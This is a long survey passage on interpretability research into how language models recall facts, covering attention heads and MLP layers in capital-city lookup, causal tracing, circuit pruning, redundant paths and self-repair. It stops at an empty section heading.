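Apart from the last one, these values are too consistent for chance to be a good explanation. They are somewhat inflated, though, because Lv and colleagues chose the layer partly by its alignment. In GPT-2 large, the capital first narrowly overtakes the country at layer 22, but they place the conversion at layer 27, where the gap widens sharply and the cosine is highest. OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, behaved differently on the one prompt they examined in detail. After "the capital of England is", the intercept of its MLP20 pointed from "England" toward "not", with a cosine of 0.778.

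In Llama-2-7B, heads L19H8 and L21H15 carry the country to the last position, so the first half of the account holds up better across models than the second. Even so, the model gives the capital an average probability of only 29%, compared with 77% in the chat-trained version. GPT-2 small gives the capital an even lower probability, partly because its last layer suppresses it in favour of frequent words.

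Jin and colleagues found a smaller role for late MLP layers. When they zeroed the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL a few layers at a time, early layers mattered a great deal and late ones hardly at all, while attention in the middle and late layers was crucial at the last position. The top token in an attention layer's output also matched the final answer much more often than the top token in an MLP layer's output did, but this comparison relies on the logit lens, which would have missed MLP10's contribution in GPT-2 small. The ablation result, which doesn't have this weakness, could mean that in larger models the heads do most of the conversion, as L9H8 partly does in GPT-2 small, or that a false capital in the prompt changes how the model retrieves the answer.

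### When the prompt gives a false capital

Several studies put a false capital in the prompt so that it competes with the one the model recalls. Yu and colleagues used 62,992 prompts covering 248 countries, with London as the capital of Poland as their example. They found that the frequency of the country and the city affected the answer, and that larger models were more likely to give the memorised capital. This change came first for the most frequent countries.

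"Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models" tested Pythia-1.4B on prompts that gave a false capital, such as London for Poland. It used direct logit attribution to score each of the model's 384 heads by how much more the head favoured the memorised city, Warsaw, than London. L15H7, which the paper calls the memory head, consistently favoured the memorised city, while a head in layer 19 favoured the city in the prompt. The paper then multiplied each head's value vectors by a constant and reran the model. A negative constant on L15H7 raised the rate of false answers from 26% to 86.2% and lowered the rate of memorised answers from 43% to 4%. Scaling the same head up had much less effect, raising memorised answers only to about 50%.

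With a negative constant, L15H7 subtracts what it would normally add, so these figures don't measure how well Pythia would recall capitals without the head. The intervention also increased the number of outputs that began with "The capital of", the country's name and "is", as the false statement in the prompt does, from 7,961 to 57,440. Of the outputs with that opening, 92% went on to give the false city. Yu and colleagues suggest that turning the head down makes the model attend more to the prompt and copy from it. If so, the fall in memorised answers is partly due to increased copying.

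The effect of country frequency vanished after the intervention. Yu and colleagues count this as a success, but only 4% of answers were memorised by then, which left little for frequency to influence. A different sample of prompts led them to another head, L11H11, which had a similar effect to L15H7 when they turned it down, although they found its weights harder to interpret.

The same settings failed on CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many domains, such as which company developed the Apple A5 chip. The model gave fewer memorised answers, fewer false answers from the prompt, and more answers that were neither.

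Jin and colleagues had more success with groups of heads. They used path patching on prompts with false capitals to find heads that supported the memorised answer, then set the outputs of those heads to zero. They also tried the same removal on three other relations. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false statement before and after the removal.

| Relation | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B |
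|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 40.8 → 68.9 | 62.5 → 99.3 | 53.7 → 97.4 |
| Official language | 57.8 → 74.8 | 58.5 → 90.6 | 80.3 → 99.9 |
| Country | 62.8 → 75.7 | 46.0 → 86.7 | 46.8 → 94.7 |
| Continent | 58.5 → 66.7 | 56.8 → 64.9 | 69.1 → 99.4 |

They conclude that the heads are universal memory heads, not specific to any one relation. But all four relations in the table concern geography, so the heads might deal with places in general rather than all facts, which would be compatible with Yu and colleagues' failure on CounterFact. Removing the heads was also a fairly weak intervention in GPT-2 XL, since a plain instruction to rely on the prompt got 87.5% on capitals with all the heads intact.

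### Do heads keep their roles?

A memory head should favour the memorised answer however the prompt presents the false one. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this in Gemma-2B, a small Google model. Their prompts gave the false capital either in a single sentence or in a coherent passage with supporting detail. They identified the four heads whose removal had the largest effect with the single sentence. Removing two of these had the opposite effect with the passage. For example, removing L9H3 raised the probability of the false capital by 0.13 with the single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the passage.

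The effects of removing separate heads are also not additive. With the longer passage, the correct capital had a probability of 0.03. Removing the head with the best individual result raised this to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it to only 0.14. Li and colleagues think that removing early heads changes the input to later ones, which then behave differently.

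One of their results suggests that some heads may look like memory heads only because the model was already about to give the memorised answer. Removing almost any attention or MLP layer made the correct capital less likely on prompts without a false statement, but more likely on prompts with the persuasive passage. Removing a layer apparently lowers the probability of whichever answer the model currently favours.

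When a prompt misstates a country's capital, whether the model repeats the false answer or gives the memorised one depends heavily on the wording. In a 2026 replication covering 218 countries, Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement fixed and varied only the request that followed. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital in the question-and-answer format that Yu and colleagues had used, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country. In Pythia-2.8B, adding a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%, though such filler lowered the share in many models outside the Pythia family. Changing "is London" to "is not London" cut false answers from 51% to 9% in the largest Pythia model but made no difference in the smallest.

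The replication didn't intervene on any heads, so it can't confirm or refute the ones that Yu and colleagues found. It applied the logit lens to all 31 models. In each family, the memorised and false answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network, where L9H8 and L15H7 are in their respective models. The rough location of the competition between the answers is better established than the identity of the heads involved. When researchers pick a head using a single question format, some of its apparent role probably comes from that format.

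### Memory against the prompt, and memory against a prior

These experiments test the model's memory against the prompt, which differs from testing it against a statistical prior. London competes with Warsaw as an answer because the prompt mentions London. Regularities in the training text make Lagos compete with Abuja even in a plain sentence with no false statement. A head that helps the model avoid repeating a false answer from the prompt therefore may not help it avoid naming a better-known city.

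The score that Yu and colleagues used compares only the memorised capital with the city in the prompt, so it can't be used to distinguish a head that retrieves the capital from one that promotes the country's cities in general. Suppose the prompt claims that London is the capital of Nigeria. A head that promoted Abuja and Lagos equally would still get a high score as a memory head, even though it didn't help the model choose between them.

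L15H7 may be a head of this kind. Yu and colleagues split its output-value matrix into separate output directions and projected each one through the unembedding to see which tokens it favours. One direction favours "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens". Another favours "Italian", "Italy", "Giovanni", "pasta" and "Naples", but "Rome" is not among its top ten tokens. These lists look like words associated with a country, as co-occurrence in the training text would produce, and show little sign of the relation between a country and its capital.

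## Do other kinds of fact take the same route?

In GPT-2 small, a few attention heads carry the country to the last position, where the model converts it to a capital. Country names are short and very common, but many facts concern things with longer and rarer names, like the Space Needle or a particular baseball player. The model has to combine several tokens to work out what such a name refers to. Studies of broader sets of facts find that much of this processing happens at the subject's own tokens, before the last position uses information from them.

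### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that blurs the subject with noise instead of replacing it with another subject. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", it takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every activation.
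2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which lowers the probability of "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but overwrite one activation, at one token and one layer, with its clean value.

The activation's effect is the rise in the answer's probability from the corrupted run to the restored one.

Over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the answer's average probability was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% with noise. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, around layer 15 of 48, raised it to 15.0% (this figure is from the appendix, and the main text gives a slightly larger gain). The effect peaked again in the last layers at the prompt's last position, as expected so close to the prediction.

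Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer did almost nothing, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs around layer 17 raised the probability of the correct answer by 6.6 percentage points, while restoring attention outputs raised it by at most 1.6. At the prompt's last position, attention mattered more, and its effect peaked around layer 32. When the researchers restored the subject's vector but held the MLP layers at their corrupted outputs, vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers mostly kept it. The MLP layers in between apparently turn the name into something that later layers can use. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers recall the subject's properties and that attention then copies the information to the last position.

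The noise hides the subject but leaves "is in downtown" intact, so the 8.5% that survives probably includes some relation prior, along with any subject information the noise failed to hide. Much like the log ratio, restoration therefore measures what the subject adds, and it has the same weakness with surface cues. When GPT-2 XL gave the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was "Madame", which looks more like a guess from a French title than recall of an 18th-century aristocrat. Choosing prompts that the model completes correctly doesn't exclude lucky guesses. Saynova and colleagues later repeated the tracing separately for different types of prediction.

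Causal tracing also doesn't show that a fact is stored only at the peak. Bau Lab's *Factual Association* discusses experiments in which researchers changed a fact by editing weights elsewhere.

The two peaks recur in other models. Meng and colleagues found them in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports them in four models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers at the subject's last token. There is therefore better evidence that this token matters than that its MLP layers do.

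### Enrichment, relation, extraction

Causal tracing shows which vectors hold useful information, but not when that information reaches the last position. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied the timing in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by blocking attention, a method called attention knockout that Jin and colleagues later applied to prompts with false capitals. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 facts from CounterFact that the model completed correctly.

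Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35–45%. This effect peaked in earlier layers, matching the order Jin and colleagues found. These drops are somewhat misleading, because blocking the first token of a prompt harms the prediction whatever that token is. With the first token left visible, the largest drop for the subject was 40%, but the effect of blocking the relation still peaked in earlier layers.

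Geva and colleagues describe three stages. First, the subject's last token accumulates related information, a process they call enrichment. Information about the relation then moves to the last position. Finally, attention heads at that position extract the answer from the enriched subject.

To measure enrichment, they applied the logit lens to the subject's last token, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and calculated what share appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Zeroing a run of early MLP layers reduced the share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention layers.

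This measure can't distinguish facts from co-occurrence, since any uncommon word that appears in text about the subject raises the score. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". An enriched vector may hold facts about Sukarno, loose associations with Southeast Asia, or both.

Extraction is more selective. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer wrote a vector at the last position whose top token was the model's final answer. At least one MLP layer did so for 31.3%. When an attention layer did this, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject's own position, so attention wasn't just copying the most prominent word there. Extraction also depended on enrichment, since giving the attention layers an early version of the subject's vector reduced the extraction rate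 by up to half.

Like L9H8 with capitals, some of these heads store associations in their own weights. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose output-value matrix linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. One head links "iPod" to "Apple", which could fairly be called a stored fact. Another links the "van" in Philippus van Limborch, a Dutch theologian, to "Dutch" and "Amsterdam", a surface cue that would work for almost anyone called "van". Finding a head that maps names to correct answers therefore doesn't show that it stores facts about individuals.

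In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) find several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up on the correct answer, so no single head has to supply it alone.

### How a model looks up an athlete's sport

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how early MLP layers enrich a name. They studied 1,500 athletes whose sport (baseball, basketball or American football) Pythia 2.8B could identify. Athletes are a good test because one part of a name is rarely enough to identify the sport. The model has to link Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan to basketball without doing the same for every Michael or every Duncan.

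They found that attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the parts of the name at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 then convert the combined name into a vector that encodes the sport. Several attention heads, most notably L16H20, carry the sport to the last position.

The team tested this account by first replacing everything from layer 16 onward with a fixed linear readout, calculated from L16H20's weights and the unembedding vectors of the three sports. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. They then gave the model only the name, removed attention after layer 1 and took the readout after layer 6. Accuracy was still 85%. The model apparently retrieves the sport when it processes the name, whether or not the sport is needed later in the sentence.

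With only three sports to choose from, a random guess is right a third of the time. The team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%, which reduces the number of lucky guesses but doesn't eliminate them. Names also carry some information about the sport. For athletes with two-token names, a linear classifier could predict the sport with about 50% accuracy from the sum of the two tokens, before any processing by the lookup layers. Only the improvement over that accuracy can be attributed to those layers.

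Google DeepMind's researchers then tried to explain the lookup itself, but got stuck. They first considered a simple scheme in which each neuron responds to certain combinations of first and last names and adds every fact the model has stored about those people. All five MLP layers could then work in parallel, but cutting the connections between them reduced performance, so the layers must build on one another. Under this scheme, the same neurons should also matter for every fact about an athlete. When the team ablated neurons one at a time and measured nine facts about Michael Jordan, the effects on different facts were almost unrelated. The only moderate correlation was between the effects on the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympics.

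They then considered a two-step scheme in which early layers would scramble each name into a code unrelated to the codes of similar names, and later layers would look up that code. If so, the sport should be unreadable during the scrambling and then appear suddenly. Instead, it became gradually easier to read, with a larger improvement at layer 5. MLP outputs were also larger for known names than for unknown ones, although pure scrambling would treat both alike. These tests did not rule out a looser version, in which the early layers scramble names but also store some facts, because it is hard to refute.

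One neuron in layer 5 did have a recognisable role. It responded more to baseball players than to other athletes, and replacing its output with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links".

The researchers judged that they had "mostly failed" at the ambitious version of their goal. There may be little structure to find, since knowing one athlete's sport hardly helps with another's. Two years later, *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) still described the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear. Single neurons seem to be the wrong unit for separating facts from priors, because each fact depends on many neurons and even the baseball neuron has other uses.

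### Which layers are "mid-to-late"?

In a model's factual recall, the lookup at the subject happens in earlier layers than the extraction at the last position. People sometimes say that recall happens in the mid-to-late layers, which describes only the extraction.

| Study | Model | At the subject's last token | At the last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, 48 layers | MLP layers around 17 | Attention layers around 32 |
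| Geva and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, 48 layers | Early MLP layers | Heads mostly in layers 24–45 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B, 32 layers | MLP layers 2–6 | Several heads, notably L16H20 |

The exact layers identified also depend on the measurement. Causal tracing finds where restoring a vector helps most, which may be some layers after the lookup begins. In the athletes study, later MLP layers still affected the answer after the sport was readable, and the team suspected that these layers were strengthening a signal from earlier layers.

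### Facts that need another fact

"The capital of the state containing Dallas" doesn't name the state, so a model may first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also skip the middle step if "Dallas" and "Austin" appear together often enough in its training text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines this case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs. An attribution graph maps the intermediate steps between one prompt and one output. Its nodes are features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can label with a meaning.

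According to a review of the paper by the blogger ht0324, the model activates features for Dallas and then Texas, and combines Texas with features for "capital" to produce Austin. A graph like this is only a hypothesis about the mechanism, so the researchers test it by altering the features. Lindsey and colleagues report that they could manipulate the Texas step as well as see it. This is better evidence that the model links two facts than a correct answer would be, because a direct association between Dallas and Austin could produce the same answer without Texas. Austin also isn't the largest city in Texas, so the model can't have answered by naming the largest one. This is still only one example, which the paper uses as its introduction.

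### Facts that depend on the year

The correct object for a subject and relation can change over time, though most of these experiments assume there is only one. Cristiano Ronaldo, for example, played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" in four models with 7–8 billion parameters. They kept only cases where the model gave different correct answers for different years.

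Attention knockout showed that information about the year enters at two places. The subject's tokens attend to the year in the early and middle layers, and the last position attends to it directly from the middle layers onward. Blocking attention from the relation to the year had little effect.

When recall goes through the subject, the year changes which answers the enriched vector promotes. The researchers patched the vector at the subject's last token from one year's prompt into the other's. This raised the logit of the first year's answer and lowered that of the second year's, while the logits of answers for other years hardly changed. They also estimated a general "2010 rather than 2020" change from other subjects, but this reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of the change was specific to the person or organisation in the prompt.

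The relation then affects which heads read that vector. Niwa and colleagues selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject changed most when the relation changed, relative to when the year changed. Removing what these heads read from the subject changed the model's top answer on 52–67% of prompts, compared with 8–12% for randomly chosen heads with similar-sized contributions.

The direct route depends on MLP layers. Adding one year's signal to the last position in the other year's run closed as much as 49% of the logit gap between the answers. When the researchers held the MLP outputs at that position fixed, the signal closed at most 1%. This is closer to Lv and colleagues' proposal for capitals in GPT-2 small, where an MLP layer does some of the conversion, than to extraction by attention alone.

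The two routes work in parallel. Their separate effects added up to within 5% of the combined effect in three models and 7% in the fourth, and most prompts used both. Questions about who held which position relied more on the route through the subject, while questions about sports teams relied more on the direct route. All the prompts put the year before the subject, though. If the year came after the subject, the subject's tokens couldn't attend to it, so the route through the subject would be impossible.

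This design controls for the relation prior unusually well. Both prompts contain the same subject and relation, so a general preference for famous clubs can't explain why the answer changes with the year. Co-occurrence is harder to exclude, because text about Ronaldo that mentions 2020 also tends to mention Juventus.

### Recall after writing down related facts

Reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer, which gives them more than one chance to recall a fact. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that this helped Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B answer simple questions, though it isn't obvious why it should when there are no steps to work through. Even with up to 100 tries per question, the models were more likely to produce a correct answer with reasoning on, so reasoning did more than make already likely answers more likely.

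Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Normal reasoning gave about 28% and 57%, so the filler provided most of the gain when the model answered once. The gap between filler and normal reasoning was larger when the model had many tries.

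The content of the reasoning also helps. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had listed while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the improvement over many tries, while meaningless text of similar length did much worse. For example, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but answered correctly when given a list of the first nine.

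These experiments measure outputs, so they don't show whether the list helps the same heads and MLP layers retrieve the answer. The list could activate a stored association that the question alone didn't activate strongly enough, which would fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that models encode many facts they fail to recall. But a list of nine kings also indicates what kind of name should come next and which names to rule out, so it would improve a guess too.

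Errors in the list also matter. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the listed facts were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions produce more errors in both the lists and the answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

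## How small, how unique and how specific are these circuits?

Two of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, L9H8 and L10H0, carry the country to the last position. The full circuit for capitals may be larger, because the strongest components don't necessarily work by themselves. If a small part of the network retrieved capitals, did nothing else and had no substitutes, researchers could remove it and see what the model predicts from statistical priors alone.

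### How much of the network can go

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for self-contained circuits by deleting connections. They treated GPT-2 medium as a graph with an edge between every pair of components, except heads in the same layer. An existing algorithm, ACDC, went through the edges one by one and scored each by how far the log probability of the correct object fell when the edge carried zeros:

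$$S(e) = \log P(o \mid s,r) - \log P_{\setminus e}(o \mid s,r)$$

Here $P_{\setminus e}$ is the probability without edge $e$. If the drop was below a threshold, the algorithm permanently removed the edge. Yao and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005.

The researchers built one circuit for each of 14 relations, nearly always from facts the model already got right, and ran it with every other edge in the model set to zero. They used a lenient measure, counting an answer as correct if it ranked among the top ten tokens. On the facts used to build them, the circuits averaged 73%, compared with 98% for the full model. On held-out facts, the circuits averaged 47% and the full model 44%, while random circuits of the same size scored zero.

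| Relation | Edges | Building facts: full model | Building facts: circuit | Held-out facts: full model | Held-out facts: circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 451 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Country's language | 329 | 100% | 100% | 16% | 75% |
| Landmark's country | 278 | 100% | 60% | 16% | 36% |
| Person's native language | 92 | 100% | 76% | 50% | 76% |
| Birthplace guessed from a name | 276 | 100% | 57% | 7% | 57% |

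The paper reports that less than 10% of the graph remains. GPT-2 medium has about 81,000 possible edges between components, so 451 edges would be closer to half a percent. The capitals result is hard to interpret because the full model failed on every held-out capital, so the test can't show whether the circuit retrieves capitals in general or only the ones used to build it.

On several other relations, the circuit did better than the full model on held-out facts. Yao and colleagues suggest that the rest of the network adds noise that hides what the model has stored. A relation prior could also explain the improvement. The native-language circuit scored 76% both on facts the model knew and on a set of which it knew only half, and the birthplace circuit scored 57% on both of its sets. A circuit that put the same few common languages or countries in the top ten for every subject would score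 the same on both sets, because its score wouldn't depend on whether the model knew the fact.

Zeroing everything outside the circuit is a harsh test. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) instead replace the activations outside the circuit with those from a corrupted prompt. One of their tasks gives GPT-2 small the prompt "Tirana, the capital of". The corrupted prompt has Brasilia in place of Tirana, and they measure performance as the logit of "Albania" minus that of "Brazil". They aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the model's 32,491 edges that kept at least 85% of its performance.

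Testing so many edges separately is slow, so researchers estimate each edge's effect from gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an edge's activation between the clean and corrupted prompts by the slope of the loss at the clean prompt. If that slope is near zero, even an important edge gets a score near zero. EAP-IG reduces this problem by averaging the slope over several blends of the two prompts. According to *EAP-GP* (2025), with 97.8% of the edges removed, circuits found with EAP keep about 58% of GPT-2 small's performance on a country-capital task, while those found with EAP-IG keep 91%.

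The remaining 2.2% of edges is about 715 edges. Because the rest of the network still processes a sentence about a capital, the 91% measures only how well those edges distinguish one country from another.

### Several routes to the same fact

Pruning finds one circuit that works but doesn't show whether others would work too. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested this in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They focused on the subject's tokens, where much of the lookup happens. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they asked which layers have to process "Angela Merkel" before the model can answer "German".

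The first of two patching operations, lock, copies the subject's vectors after a given layer into all later layers, so that no later layer can change them. The subject needs no more processing after the earliest layer at which the model still gives the answer under this lock. On average, this was layer 4.6 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and layer 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, which has 36.

The second operation, isolate, tests a chosen set of layers, called a path. The first layer in the path receives the raw embedding of "Angela Merkel", and each later one receives the output of the path layer before it. The skipped layers hold activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". If the model still answers "German", the skipped layers aren't needed for that answer. A greedy search builds the path by skipping as many layers as it can at each step. In the Merkel example,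 the embedding can skip to layer 4 but not to layer 5, and the output of layer 4 can then skip to layer 8.

Hochman and colleagues ran this search on 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model. Counting the embedding as a step, the average path had 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen. Only a third of the Llama paths skipped any layers, so most were an unbroken run of early layers. In Qwen, 79% of paths skipped at least one layer.

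The researchers then repeated the search without requiring the path to end by the layer that lock had identified. They found a different path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths were longer, averaging 9.47 steps in Llama and 10.47 in Qwen, and ended around layers 14 and 18 respectively. For about a third of prompts, the researchers could also join the start of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer.

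It is unclear whether the models ever use these alternative paths. Hochman and colleagues caution that the paths may be remnants of training that play no part in a normal run, but a greedy search also probably misses many paths that would work. Their location also depends on the patching. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with Merkel's own vector from the previous step instead of Gates's activations, the average end point in Llama moved from layer 14 to almost 18, while the number of steps hardly changed.

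The final vector in a path doesn't always hold everything the model needs. When the researchers gave the later layers only that vector, with information about another subject everywhere before it, Llama failed on 44.5% of its original paths and Qwen on 56%. In those cases, later tokens must also have used information about the subject from earlier steps.

The Bill Gates activations are a good control for the relation prior, since they favour languages in general as much as Merkel's do, but they don't control for surface cues. "Merkel" is a recognisably German name, so a set of layers that only detected German surnames would be mistaken for a path that recalls Merkel's mother tongue. Some of the redundant paths may just be different ways of guessing German from her name.

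### Circuits with almost nothing in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched directly for circuits that do the same job with different parts. Their main task was indirect object identification, a standard test for circuit methods. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary" rather than "John". The search learns which edges of GPT-2 small to keep, with a penalty for edges already used in earlier circuits.

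Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit, which is close to what chance would give. Across 20 runs, the circuits used 7,382 different edges, and only 11 appeared in all 20. The researchers found similarly low overlap on grammar tasks and on completing code documentation, but they didn't test factual recall.

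They also reran ACDC, the algorithm that Yao and colleagues used, changing only the order in which it went through each layer's heads. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, as in Yao and colleagues' experiments, the runs selected 6,951 edges in total, 302 of which appeared in every run. The 451 edges for capitals may therefore be just one of many possible selections.

These circuits may work differently from the full model. The smallest has three edges, running from the input through the first MLP layer and head L10H7 to the output, and chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. On Lv and colleagues' prompts about capitals, L10H7 seemed to suppress the country's name. If it also suppresses names here, it would lower the score of "John", which appears twice, more than that of "Mary", which would be enough to pass a test that compares only those two names. The full model could still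 rely mainly on other heads that copy "Mary".

When several circuits work, researchers usually choose the one with the best faithfulness score, which measures how closely a circuit's output matches the full model's. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from four search methods. On four tasks in pretrained models, none of them factual recall, the circuit that performed worse on new prompts got the higher score in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. In those cases, choosing the higher-scoring circuit lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on average, so most of the errors involved circuits of similar quality.

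That result came from replacing activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. When the researchers used zeros instead, the worse circuit scored higher in 38–44% of pairs, so the scores identified the better circuit only a little more often than random choice would. The comparison somewhat favors activations from other prompts, because the researchers also used them when measuring performance on new prompts. Their explanation is that components inside a circuit still depend on signals from outside it, and unnatural signals disturb some circuits more than others. When they restored some of the intact model's signals, the better circuit scored higher in 96 of 100 cases they had selected.

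### Backups and counterweights

Some redundancy appears only when researchers remove a component. In the task with Mary and John, three heads in GPT-2 small normally copy the right name to the output, and eight known backup heads can partly replace them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks all 141 heads other than the main three by their effect when ablated one at a time. In this ranking, a backup head has a 60% chance of outranking a head that isn't a backup, compared with 50% in a random ordering. Once the three main heads are removed, ranking the rest by how much their effects have grown raises this chance to 94%. A search that tests heads one at a time, like the one that found L9H8 and L10H0, could easily miss any backups those two heads have.

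According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, the strength of this compensation, or self-repair, also varies widely between prompts and sometimes exceeds the effect of the removed component. Some of it comes from a change in how the final vector is rescaled when part of the sum is missing, rather than from a response by other components.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups wait for damage. They asked four models with 7–9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of simply ablating these neurons, the researchers changed their signal by degrees and measured how much each later component $r$ then supported the verdict. They fitted a straight line:

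$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The strength $\lambda$ is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the neurons carry no information about true or false, and −1 when they carry the signal for the opposite verdict. For 68 of 81 later components, the slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero, and lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at others fairly well. A backup that switched on after damage would instead do nothing until $\lambda$ had fallen far enough, then jump. In 52 cases the slope was negative, so the component counteracted the neurons' signal in a normal run and counteracted it less as the signal weakened. This reduction accounts for most of the component's apparent help after ablation.

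The researchers chose the 81 components because they promote or suppress words for true and false, so the share of opposing components may be lower elsewhere. Judging a statement also differs from completing one, but McGrath and colleagues report a similar effect in factual recall, where late MLP layers lower the score of the leading token. If other components also oppose the heads that carry facts, ablating a head would remove both its contribution and some of that opposition, so the measured drop would understate the head's contribution.

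### Are the components specific to one task?

Li and Subramani tested specificity on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the task with Mary and John, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of school science questions. They used five models with 2–4 billion parameters. None of the tasks involves recalling capitals, though the science questions come closest.

Each task's circuit consists of the heads and MLP layers whose EAP-IG scores were in the top 10% for at least half of the task's 1,000 examples. The same method was then applied to individual MLP neurons.

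| Measure | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The same heads and MLP layers recur across examples of a task, but they also recur across tasks. Ablating another task's circuit hurts performance on a task almost as much as ablating that task's own circuit. Neurons are much more specific, but the ones that matter mostly differ from one example to the next. In Gemma-2-2B, the features that a separate network learns to pick out behaved much like neurons.

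A second scoring method, relevance patching, showed a similar contrast between components and neurons but produced largely different circuits. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

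Circuits look more specific when researchers test whether a circuit can produce a behaviour. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) does this for pairs of tasks. Of 20 circuits, each built for one task in a pair, 13 scored below 0.30 on the other task, on a scale where 0 is no better than the fully corrupted model. This is consistent with Li and Subramani, because two tasks may need different connections between components even if they need the same MLP layers and removing those layers hurts both.

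The same experiments show that one circuit can combine two mechanisms. In GPT-2, a circuit built for continuing sequences scored −0.47 on the task with Mary and John, but one built from an equal mix of both tasks scored 0.63 on each. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its score couldn't tell that it covered two tasks. Similarly, a model may recall some capitals in a dataset and guess others because the city is famous, and a single circuit could cover both and still score well.

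### Finding a fact and changing it

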